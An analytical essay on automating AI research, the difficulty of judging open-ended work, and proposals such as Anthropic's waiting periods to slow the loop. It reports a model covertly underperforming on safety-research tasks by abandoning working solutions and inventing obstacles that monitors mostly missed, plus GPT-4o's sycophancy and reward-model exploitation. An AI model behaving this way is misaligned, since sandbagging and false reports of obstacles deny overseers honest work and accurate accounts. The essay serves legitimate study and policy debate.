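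Other parts of the scenario look too fast. It suggests that by March 2027, AI systems might complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. In November 2026, METR measured a task length of about one working week, with 50% reliability. If that length doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about two weeks by March and a full year's work in the middle of 2028.

The scenario's most important assumption is that models can judge work that has no answer key. The evidence from 2026 supports this assumption much less than it supports rapid progress on tasks a computer can check.

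### Is it still worth improving oversight?

The main argument for accepting the gain in capability is Christiano's point that safe methods have to compete with less careful ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a similar case for Anthropic as a company, arguing that a successful developer with good safety practices can press its competitors to adopt them in a "Race to the Top". But Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

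Whether this argument works for oversight research depends on what developers would do without that research. If they would train models on hard-to-judge tasks anyway, using flawed proxies, then better oversight replaces those proxies with a better signal and makes the resulting systems safer. But if the lack of a good signal would have stopped them, better oversight lets them go ahead with the training.

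OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings and the model began to flatter users, so at least one developer has used a poor signal when it had no better one. *DeepSeek-R1*, on the other hand, reports that its developers used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because models find ways to exploit them in large-scale training. They added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. A judge that was harder to fool would have let them train on such rewards for longer, and on more kinds of task. Better oversight can therefore increase capability, probably most on open-ended tasks that can't be checked automatically.

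A second argument is that the loop can also do safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

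The agents could measure each of those failures, so they could try an idea and see whether the number improved. Choosing what to work on has no such measurement. In *TASTE*, also from August, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least as well as the model about 4% of the time, so the result is only modest evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

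The newer models were stronger on most other tests, so general progress did not improve their research judgement. Experts also disagree with each other, judging by the 77% figure, and their labels may not identify the proposals that would turn out best. But developers who want to automate safety research currently have no better guide than these labels. For now, the loop can help with safety problems that someone has already learned to measure, but people still have to find the others.

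Models may also put less effort into safety work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed.

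OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts. Many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, sound harmful out of context, and OpenAI said that refusing them openly would arguably have been right. The problem is that the model did worse work without telling anyone. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

On those figures, safety research got about five-eighths as much finished work from the same model. A company that gave both kinds of research equal computing power would speed up capabilities more than safety. It might not notice, because poor results on a hard safety problem would seem normal. OpenAI could measure the gap only because it used matched tasks with known standards, which real safety research usually lacks.

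### Does faster research mean faster effects?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that a faster loop would change society at the same speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital with a better diagnostic model, for example, still has to retrain its staff, change its records and settle who is liable for mistakes.

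They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with verifiable answers and performance on open-ended tasks, which fits the contrast between the two automated research studies. They mainly recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

The argument is strongest for benefits and harms that depend on wide adoption. It is less reassuring about AI companies themselves, where a few thousand people who already use the newest models can change their working methods in weeks. Research inside these companies still has bottlenecks, though, as the fourfold speed-up in *AI 2027* illustrates. A capable system that escaped control or was stolen could also do damage before any other organisation had adopted it.

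### Proposals to slow the loop

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

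Amodei's November essay made a more specific proposal, a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. The law would also set a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the relevant passage. Amodei points out that AI has helped to build AI for years, such as by writing code that filters data, so banning all such help would make little sense. He sees the danger at the other extreme, where each model builds the next and nobody intervenes or understands the process.

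Amodei suggests that a company that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. The company could keep using older models in the meantime. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. This would give people time to study each new model before it is used to develop the next one.

Anthropic has started a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research. Separately, it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called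 six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project estimated what each measure would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
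| A wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the delay holds up one training run while the rest of the company's research continues, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model. All these figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

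Lifland called the waiting period promising but too short. The AI Futures Project thinks that many years of slower progress may be needed to make the risks very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the project favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international agreement. Häggström calculated that if six more generations of models lead to one that nobody can stop, and no progress happens during the waits, then waiting 14 days each time would delay that model by 84 days. He also objected that Anthropic would not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors did. Amodei responds to calls for a full stop by arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

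David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized the proposals from the opposite side of the debate. In September, he argued that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Axios later reported that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggested that the companies might want to block new competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the plan was received coldly outside Anthropic.

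Anthropic partly answered the September complaint by adopting the 14-day trial and training delay without waiting for a law. The charge of regulatory capture applies better to the audits and risk assessments, which cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, than to the waiting period. The waiting period would mostly restrict whoever is in front, because it covers only models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones.

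Any such rule also needs a boundary between capability research and safety research. Anthropic's wording allows it to use a new model for safety work during the 14 days. If its researchers had the model build a better judge of open-ended research in that time, they could use the judge to catch bad safety proposals or to provide the reward in the next model's training. An inspector who saw only the work on the judge could not tell which use they intended.
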